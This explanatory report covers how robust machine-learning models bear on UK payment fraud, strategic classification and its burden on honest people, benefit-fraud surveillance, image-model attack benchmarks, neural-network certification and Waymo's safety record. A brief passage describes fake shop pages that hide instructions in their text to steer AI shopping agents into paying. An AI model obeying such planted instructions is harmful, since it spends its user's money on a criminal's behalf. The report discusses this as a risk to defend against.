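Britain publishes unusually detailed fraud figures. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put 2025 losses from payment fraud at £1.28 billion. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. The other £576.4 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves.

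Robust models have most to offer against unauthorised fraud, because there the criminal chooses the details of the payment and can try to make it look normal. Unauthorised losses totalled £703.4 million. The largest part, £423.5 million, came from purchases made remotely with stolen card details, and another £104.4 million was taken by criminals who broke into online, telephone or mobile bank accounts. UK Finance does not record how often criminals disguised a payment to get it past a model, so the total is only an upper limit on the unauthorised losses that robustness could prevent. Some of the losses came from simple methods, such as distracting people at cash machines and stealing their cards.

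Even unauthorised fraud often begins with deceiving a person. Banks send customers one-time passcodes to confirm online payments, and criminals persuade customers to read them out, so the payment arrives with a correct code. A model might still detect that the device is new, but if it treats a correct code as proof of identity, making it robust to small changes in the amount or time will not help.

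Authorised fraud is even harder for robust models to prevent, because the real customer pays from their own phone with the right password. Models can still help, and criminals shape these payments in ways that resemble evasion. Investment scams often start with small sums that don't look unusual, and the average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments. Banks can also look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money, and a robust model might be harder for a network of mules to fool. But a bank may have exactly the same information about a payment into a real investment and a payment into a fake one, in which case robust training can't help a model tell them apart.

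### Have criminals moved from machines to people?

Unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent in 2025, while authorised losses rose by 19 per cent. One possible explanation is that banks' systems have become harder to fool, so criminals target customers instead. The table uses UK Finance's annual figures and, for 2026, those in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses | Authorised share |
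|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m | 35% |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m | 44% |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m | 40% |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m | 39% |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m | 39% |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m | 45% |
| First half of 2026 | £343.5m | £316.0m | 48% |

Some other evidence is consistent with this. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised cases fell by 17 per cent and authorised cases rose by 25 per cent. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that helped to produce the UK Finance report, found that attacks using malware or remote access to a victim's computer had declined at British banks, while attempted scams had risen by 62 per cent. Ireland's central bank also found that the authorised share of payment fraud had risen, from 35 per cent in 2024 to more than 45 per cent, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

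But the number of unauthorised fraud cases rose by 11 per cent in 2025, to a record 3.81 million. Criminals tried to steal about £2.38 billion, some 6 per cent more than in 2024, and banks blocked £1.68 billion of it. Losses fell because banks blocked a larger share of the money, 70 per cent compared with 67. In the first half of 2026, companies filed a record number of cases with the UK's National Fraud Database, more than 220,000. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to criminals taking over accounts and using other people's identities, which are attacks on the checks that banks and other companies run.

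The authorised share hasn't risen steadily over the longer record either, since it was already 44 per cent in 2021 and then fell for two years. The mix of authorised fraud also changed in 2025, when losses to criminals posing as bank staff or the police fell by 18 per cent and losses to investment scams rose by 40 per cent to £221.5 million. UK Finance thinks warnings and publicity probably explain the drop in impersonation losses, and it traces many investment scams to adverts on social media. Neither explanation involves fraud models becoming harder to fool.

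The figures are consistent with criminals switching from fooling machines to fooling people, but they don't prove it, because they measure losses and don't track individual criminals. They also don't cover how robust each bank's models were, so we can't tell from them whether robustness pushed any criminals towards scams.

### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people who fall for authorised fraud when the payment goes to another UK account. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and a bank can refuse customers who were careless, unless they were vulnerable.

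The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The consultancy collected data from 23 firms and compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023. Monthly losses were 21 per cent lower in that first year, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. Banks reimbursed 65 per cent of losses, up from 54 per cent.

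The rule changed what banks stood to lose, and they responded partly with technology. One firm that had not been in a voluntary reimbursement scheme reviewed its controls, then added machine-learning models, delays on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money. Receiving banks had rarely paid for scams before, so they had little to gain from looking for mule accounts. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that ratio by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent.

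Frontier Economics took this pattern as evidence that the rule was a key cause. It is reasonable evidence, but firms with unusually high fraud rates would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and the rule applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributed the whole fall to the policy, which is more than Frontier Economics claimed.

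Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million if the rule caused the entire fall. If it caused less than about 60 per cent of the fall, it cost more than it saved. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the benefit was larger than estimated.

Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics calculated that if the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams not yet reported had fallen in line with the rest, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

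### Two figures for the same fraud

The 21 per cent fall is compatible with UK Finance's 19 per cent rise because the two figures measure different things. UK Finance compared 2025 with 2024 and counted each fraud when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics used 2023 as its baseline and counted each fraud when the victim paid. To make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics included only frauds that victims had reported within six months. It also left out business customers and payments abroad, which UK Finance includes.

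The timing matters most for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 must therefore concern payments made before the rule existed. In UK Finance's figures, authorised losses rose by about £117 million between 2023 and 2025, and investment scams account for £114 million of that. Losses from all other scams barely changed, going from £352 million to £355 million. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the trends broadly matched.

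In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that counting by payment date under-reports scams that take a long time to surface, such as romance and investment fraud, and that these are increasing significantly. The criticism is fair, and Frontier Economics had itself said that it could not yet judge the effect on long-running scams. The evaluation is good evidence that quickly discovered domestic scams took less money in the rule's first year, but it can't show that authorised fraud as a whole declined.

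Newer figures are less encouraging. In the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose by 22 per cent and the number of cases by 25 per cent. About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. Victims usually notice that within weeks, so late reports of old cases are unlikely to explain the rise in cases.

The reimbursement rate also depends on which losses are counted. The regulator reported that firms reimburse 97 per cent of claims that the rule covers, while the 65 per cent found by Frontier Economics includes losses outside it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) published data in July showing that the rule covered about 301,500 of 438,300 reported claims. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the regulator planned to consult in December 2026, after the evaluation found that victims' chances of a refund still varied between firms.

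### When software does the shopping

A robust model can't stop a fake shop from fooling a person, but it might prevent some purchase scams if people let AI agents shop and pay on their behalf. The seller would then have to mislead a model, and could test different product pages, or hide instructions in the text, until agents started to buy. Training agents on such pages might make them harder to fool, though it would not help against a page that looked exactly like an honest one.

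The potential scale is large, since purchase scams made up 71 per cent of authorised fraud cases in 2025 and cost £118.1 million. But UK Finance has no category for losses in which a criminal deceived a customer's AI agent, and its 2026 report mentions such agents only as a tool for criminals. The reimbursement rule is written for consumers who are deceived into authorising a payment, so it is unclear how it would apply when a customer's software is deceived instead.

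## Who bears the cost when a system is hard to game?

A bank that makes its fraud model robust pays for extra training and loses some accuracy. Its honest customers may also be worse off, because a rule that is hard to cheat can also be harder to satisfy. Researchers study this problem under the name strategic classification, which covers cases where people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier.

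### Raising the pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, such as one for admitting children to a school. Contestant reads it and can change whatever the rule measures, at some cost, before Jury decides. Jury wants to judge Contestant as they were before the change. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school chose pupils by counting books, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

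In Hardt and colleagues' model, Contestant only wants to be accepted, and may well deserve to be, whereas the attacker in adversarial training looks for the alteration that makes the classifier most wrong. Buying books to get accepted isn't dishonest. They call tactics like this "gaming" because they break no rule but bring an advantage nobody intended.

If Jury knows what changes cost, it can allow for them in advance. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 1 to 100, and only those who start with a score of 60 or more will repay. Applicants can raise their score for £20 a point, for instance by opening extra accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. A loan is worth £200 to each of them, so they will buy up to ten points to get one. If the pass mark is 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan. Raising it to 70 limits loans to people who start at 60 or above.

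| Starting score | Would repay? | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | no | spends nothing, refused | spends nothing, refused |
| 55 | no | spends £100, accepted | spends nothing, refused |
| 62 | yes | spends nothing, accepted | spends £160, accepted |
| 68 | yes | spends nothing, accepted | spends £40, accepted |
| 75 | yes | spends nothing, accepted | spends nothing, accepted |

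The higher mark removes all the lender's mistakes. Suppose there is one applicant at each score. Under the lower mark, ten people who would not repay got loans after spending a total of £1,100 on points. Under the higher mark, they no longer buy points or get loans, but the ten people who start between 60 and 69 spend £1,100 to show that they are qualified, which they already were. The total spent on gaming is the same, but qualified applicants now pay all of it.

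Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples when the cost of gaming has a simple form, as it does here. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They measured how accurately the rule classified, but not the burden it placed on the people it judged.

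### The social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, counted that cost. They defined the social burden of a rule $f$ as

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

Here $x$ describes a person, $x'$ is a changed description that the rule accepts, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$. The minimum is the cost of the cheapest way to pass, and the average covers only qualified people, those with $y=1$. In the lender's case, the burden is zero at a pass mark of 60 and about £27 per qualified applicant at 70.

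The theorem is that any rule that handles gaming better than the ordinary one also has a higher social burden. People make only the easiest change that gets them accepted, so every rule works like a pass mark on the probability that a person is qualified. A decision-maker who ignores gaming sets that mark at 50 per cent. Lowering it would let in more unqualified people, so the only way to do better is to raise it, and a higher mark is never easier to reach.

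The decision-maker can choose to block only some of the gaming. If the lender sets its pass mark at 65, five unqualified applicants still get loans, but the qualified spend only £300. Half the protection costs the qualified about a quarter as much, because each further point on the pass mark makes more of them spend money and makes each of them spend more. Milli and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise for organisations that hand out aid after disasters, where the qualified are people in need but gaming diverts scarce supplies. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to build the compromise into training, with a penalty that trades accuracy against social outcomes.

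The proof assumes that looking better always takes effort or money and that looking worse takes neither. It also assumes that the decision-maker expects everyone to know the rule and respond perfectly, which Milli and colleagues themselves consider unlikely. People often learn to game a system gradually, as self-published romance writers did by swapping tips in private chat groups about Amazon's book recommendations. A decision-maker could therefore start with a low threshold and raise it only as gaming spreads.

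### When gaming costs some people more

So far every applicant has paid the same price per point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups with different costs. Suppose group A still pays £20 a point but group B pays £40, perhaps because its members have less spare time or know fewer people who understand credit scores. The groups are otherwise identical, and the lender must use the same pass mark for both.

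Members of B will now buy at most five points. A pass mark of 65 sorts them perfectly, but it lets in unqualified members of A who start between 55 and 59. A mark of 70 sorts A perfectly but shuts out qualified members of B who start between 60 and 64. With one member of each group at each score, the lender makes five mistakes at any mark from 65 to 70. If a bad loan costs it more than a lost customer, it will choose 70, and all five mistakes will be rejections of qualified members of B.

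Hu and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in their model. Any sensible rule wrongly accepts only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects only members of the other. Milli and colleagues found that the burden also grows faster for a disadvantaged group as the mark rises. They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores, in which Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the mark therefore puts more of the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of gaining a point, so the exercise doesn't measure what anyone actually spent.

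Subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a pass mark of 65 and then offers to pay half of B's costs. Both groups now pay £20 a point, so the lender can raise the pass mark to 70 and make no mistakes. But a member of B who starts at 62 now spends £160 to pass, up from £120 before the subsidy. Members of A also pay more or lose their loans, and only the lender gains. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, but not that they are common. A lender can avoid the problem by offering the subsidy without changing the pass mark.

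### When the effort is real improvement

The burden theorem covers only changes that make people look better without changing the outcome being predicted. Applicants who raise their scores by paying off debts may also become safer borrowers, in which case the money isn't wasted. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can encourage this kind of effort.

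Their main example is a teacher who grades pupils on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 5 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 5 points to the homework alone. If the two count equally, an hour of study raises the grade by 3 and an hour of cheating by 2.5, so pupils study. If the test counts for 80 per cent, an hour of study still raises the grade by 3, but an hour of preparing to cheat on the test raises it by 4, so pupils cheat. The teacher can therefore discourage cheating by changing the weights, without making the course harder to pass.

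This stops working if dishonesty raises marks too much. If an hour of cheating adds 7 points to one mark and an hour of copying adds 7 to the other, half an hour of each adds 3.5 to both, which beats an hour of studying whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that teachers can encourage the effort they want only when no such swap is possible, and that a simple weighted sum is then enough. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) argues that repeated decisions could encourage improvement in the long run even where gaming is easier.

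Real improvement doesn't remove the inequality between groups, since tutoring and paying off debts are also easier for some people than others.

### Ignoring, hiding or checking what people can fake

A decision-maker can also keep the pass mark the same and give less weight to whatever is easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some lenders do, and offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. They first paid people to change particular habits, to learn which were easy to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than how much call length varied.

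When participants learned how the rule worked, standard models lost on average 23 per cent of their predictive performance, while a model that accounted for how hard it is to fake behaviour lost about 8 per cent. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people were trying to win real money. But both figures measure only the decision-maker's loss. Honest people can still suffer when a model ignores easily faked information that was the best evidence in their favour.

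Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that keeping the rule secret has its own drawbacks, because rules tend to leak and secrecy favours insiders. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a compromise in which the decision-maker publishes several possible rules and later uses one of them. Cautious applicants have to satisfy them all. This takes more effort than satisfying any one rule, but a decision-maker who chooses the whole set carefully can sometimes reduce both gaming and the burden on applicants. The experiments simulated people's responses, so they don't show whether real applicants are that cautious.

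A more familiar answer is to check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, added audits to the model. People fake a claim if

$$c_{\text{fake}}+p\,\Delta \;<\; c_{\text{honest}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught and $\Delta$ is how much worse it is to be caught than accepted. In their example, overstating one's assets costs 0.2, earning a real credential costs 0.6 and $\Delta$ is 2. If the lender catches 5 per cent of fakes, faking costs 0.3 in all and is the better choice. At 40 per cent it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The inequality puts the turning point at 20 per cent.

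Beyond that point, extra checks deter nobody else and can only hurt honest people. Suppose catching 20 per cent of fakes means wrongly accusing 1 per cent of honest applicants, and both rates rise in proportion. If the lender caught 40 per cent of fakes, it would wrongly accuse 2,000 of every 100,000 honest applicants instead of 1,000, without reducing faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that a company which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few checks and harsh penalties, because checks cost it money. Society does better with more checks and milder penalties.

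### Catching benefit fraud means watching claimants

Benefits agencies face an especially hard version of this problem, since the people who qualify are often those least able to prove it. Gaming is also a concern. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned a programme's eligibility formula and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. In another study they cite, after a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey to look poorer.

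An agency can make its system harder to fool by relying less on what people say and more on records they can't edit. In the *FraudBench* tests, one payment model was much harder to fool when attackers couldn't change the fields the institution controlled. A bank already holds such data, but a government has to collect it or link records that different offices hold for different purposes. These records cover every claimant, so the agency also ends up watching the honest majority more closely.

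The case for linking benefit records is strongest where controls have failed. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) argues for linking data across American benefit programmes, including temporary ones set up in recessions. He cites the US Department of Labor's figure that 36 per cent of payments in a pandemic unemployment scheme were improper, which he thinks understates the losses. Improper payments include honest mistakes and missing paperwork as well as fraud, so the figure doesn't show how much fraud linked records would have stopped.

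Surveillance can also change how honest people behave. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern about risk scores in child welfare. If using food stamps or public housing raises a family's risk score, parents may avoid help they need for fear of looking dangerous.

In October 2026 a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" means the reply does not rule out a model that picks out claims for review by staff, who might then refer them. The department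 gave no rates for any group.

The missing rates matter because fraud is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims will be honest. Without outcome figures, outsiders can't tell whether real checks do better than this, or whether the mistakes fall mostly on particular groups.

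The department put benefit fraud at 2.2 per cent, down from a peak of 3.0 per cent in the year to March 2022, and credited its strong controls. It listed several, including up to 3,000 extra staff, more reviews of claims that might be wrong and new legal powers under a 2025 act, so the fall is weak evidence that any one of them worked.

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and used an automated system to decide who was eligible. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants later challenged the vetting system in the High Court, which found it unconstitutional and invalid. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reported in August that the government had appealed and that the Supreme Court of Appeal would hear the case.

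The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority's risk model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019.

### Which harms come from robustness?

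The Dutch harm came mostly from a discriminatory feature in the model, a repayment rule that was far too harsh, and courts that for years gave parents no relief. A model that was easier to game would have left all three problems in place. The South African ruling also concerns whether the state may vet people this way at all, which is separate from how well the system resists false claims.

The burdens that do come from resisting manipulation are less dramatic. Honest claimants have to find documents, answer questions and let officials look through their finances, because a dishonest person could have made the same claim. This is another form of the social burden. British reviews of claims that might be wrong probably impose some of it, although the department's answer included no estimate of the time or money claimants lose.

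Robustness can also make bad data more harmful. Suppose a tax record still lists a job that a claimant lost last month. She tells the agency that she has no income, but someone hiding a job would say the same. A model built to give little weight to such statements will follow the record and reject her claim. The more an agency hardens its model in this way, the more an honest claimant depends on reaching a person who can read her dismissal letter and overrule the model.

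## Do robust models make safety-critical use possible?

Engineers call a use safety-critical if an error in it could kill or seriously injure someone. A fatal crash can't be undone, whereas a benefits agency can correct a wrong decision by paying the claimant what it owes her. Geisler and colleagues predicted in 2020 that robust models would open safety-critical uses to artificial intelligence, but a model used in a car or a hospital needs more than resistance to tampering.

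### Sandstorms, stickers and unknown diseases

A safety-critical model has to tolerate ordinary disturbances, such as rain on a lens. It has to resist tampering wherever someone has a reason to try it. It also has to respond sensibly to situations its training didn't cover, perhaps by slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. Engineers can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the other two.

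Schneider and colleagues' method recalibrates a vision model on the images it is currently receiving. It raised a standard network's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. The method depends on a long run of images with the same disturbance, like those a car receives in a sandstorm. When the researchers shuffled the corruptions so that neighbouring images had different ones, the benefit almost disappeared. The error rate stayed above 99 per cent on a collection of unaltered photographs that such networks find unusually hard. The method might therefore help a car in a sandstorm but not one that meets a strange-looking vehicle in clear weather. It also includes no defence against someone who puts stickers on a stop sign.

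A hospital could use the same method when it buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, but the method wouldn't protect against tampering. In 2018, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues attacked three medical classifiers, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, all of which worked well on ordinary images. With full access to the models, they reduced the accuracy of all three to zero. They pointed out that who gets paid depends on diagnoses, so some people have a motive to try such attacks.

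Suppose the developer trains the X-ray model to resist such attacks, and then a patient arrives with a disease that isn't on the model's list of diagnoses. An ordinary classifier still has to pick one from the list, and robust training may only make that wrong diagnosis less sensitive to small changes in the image. The model should instead give no diagnosis and send the scan to a radiologist, but the developer has to build that ability separately.

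### How robust are image models now?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image models by how many pictures they classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table below shows the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. The attacker may change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by up to 8 on the CIFAR pictures and up to 4 on ImageNet.

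| Collection | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Researchers have made real progress since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues introduced their training method and the CIFAR-10 score under attack was 46 per cent. The newest model in the league table dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed.

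Robust models also make many more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4 per cent of unaltered pictures, almost 13 times as many as the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

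This loss of accuracy matters a great deal in safety-critical work, where most inputs are genuine. Suppose every attack fools the best ordinary ImageNet model, and all mistakes do equal harm. Attackers would then have to tamper with more than 16 per cent of the images before the robust model made fewer mistakes overall. It's hard to imagine a car's cameras facing anywhere near that many attacks. As with fraud, the threshold would be lower if attacks did more damage than ordinary mistakes, for instance because attackers chose the most dangerous moments.

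People classify attacked pictures more accurately than these models do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that correctly classified 73.7 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 pictures it got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the others right, the team estimated human accuracy at about 90 per cent.

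People made some of their mistakes because the attack had changed 727 of the pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those pictures, the estimate for people rises to 96.5 per cent and the model's score to 79.5 per cent. Three raters from the same laboratory are a very small sample, but the gap is large.

More computing is unlikely to close the gap between models and people soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their training runs that larger models and more data would raise the score on the full test to about 90 per cent, where it would level off. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Better training methods could reduce the computing needed, as the team hoped.

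More training data alone also helps slowly against cruder alterations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 models with coloured masks, blur, changes of artistic style and other alterations that need no access to the model. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the alterations' success rate by 3.2 percentage points. By their formula, the success rate falls from about 36 per cent with the study's smallest collection, 1.2 million images, to about 23 per cent with its largest, 22 billion.

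Making a model ten times larger lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The effects of size and data overlap, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Careful data selection also seemed to matter, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and did at least as well as models trained on about 155 times as much data. Six people who took a simplified, ten-category version of the mask test averaged more than 93 per cent at every level of difficulty.

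All these scores apply only to the alterations tested. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on masked images, it learned to cope with masks in new shapes but not in new colours. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 league table against several types of small alteration and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between types.

A robust model's category boundaries can also differ from people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to make pairs of robust models disagree. For example, one model might label an image a lion and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time, whereas the majority choice of other people matched them about 86 per cent of the time.

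The four models' average agreement with people had to be 50 per cent, because whenever one model in a pair agreed with a person, the other had to disagree. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to create the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A car's camera would rarely capture such strange images, but the results show that a model can resist small changes to a picture and still be wrong about what is in it.

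### What can a certificate prove?

Certificates can prove facts about a model that tests with attacks can't. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few areas where researchers have proved useful facts about a neural network. The ACAS Xu system advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in tables of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the tables. Each network receives five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn, known as "clear of conflict".

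In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a program that checks whether such a network obeys a written rule for every input in a given range. Each of the network's 300 internal units either passes on the number it has calculated or outputs zero. Once we know which units are passing on their numbers, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. There are $2^{300}$ possible combinations, too many to try one by one, but Reluplex can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

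One rule was that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that every network the team checked against this rule obeyed it. It also found an input that made one network break a different rule. This is useful too, because engineers can correct the fault before anyone flies with the network.

These proofs cover the network but not the rest of the aircraft. If a sensor measures the distance wrongly, the network may give advice that is correct for the measured distance but not for the real one. A proof about a single piece of advice also doesn't guarantee that a drone following a series of them will avoid a collision.

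It would be much harder to prove something similar about a system that relies on a camera. A typical ImageNet model takes 150,528 numbers as input, and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Researchers therefore settle for proving that small alterations won't change a correct label. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified, with high probability, 71 per cent of ImageNet photographs against alterations up to a fixed total size. Spread evenly over a photograph, the largest permitted alteration would change each colour value by about a third of one step on the 255-step scale. These certificates don't protect against stickers, or against mistakes about objects the model has never seen.

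### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already runs cars without drivers in 15 American cities. In September 2026 it compared them with human drivers. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply that the cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

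An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 Waymo crashes, enough data to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large difference. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. This is a good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

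The evidence on deaths is weaker. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to have about three over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few deaths, even a large difference in the death rate could be due to chance.

It's also unclear how much of Waymo's record comes from robustness. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several types of sensor indispensable because cameras "aren't enough". Fog, for example, is less likely to completely blind a car that has radar as well as cameras. This makes the car more robust to ordinary disturbances, whether or not its image model is. But driverless cars don't get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, which would reduce crashes even if their vision were no better than a person's.

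Waymo's record shows that driverless taxis could be deployed before image models did well under attack. The best public ImageNet model still gets more than a third of photographs wrong under AutoAttack. Few people have much to gain from attacking a car, and it is harder to attack than a single photograph, because its cameras capture a sign from many angles as it approaches and an attacker has to change something physical, which other people may notice.

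### The construction closure on Highway 101

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

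Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the steps the company took after similar incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The halt was the second to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides everywhere else, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

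The cars responded badly to an unusual road layout and to officers directing traffic. No one had tampered with their inputs, and the reports don't attribute the failures to fog or a faulty sensor, so training against small changes to an image would probably not have helped. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and misjudged what to do. After the incidents in May, the company almost certainly knew that construction closures were a problem, but knowing this was not enough to fix it.

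The crash statistics and the ban are compatible. A car that endangers road workers by driving past them, but doesn't hit anyone, isn't counted in the injury crashes. A confused human driver might also enter a closure by mistake, but if a fleet of driverless cars uses the same software, every car in it may make the same mistake in the same place. The fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate and still handle a rare situation badly.

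### Does a more robust system make everyone safer?

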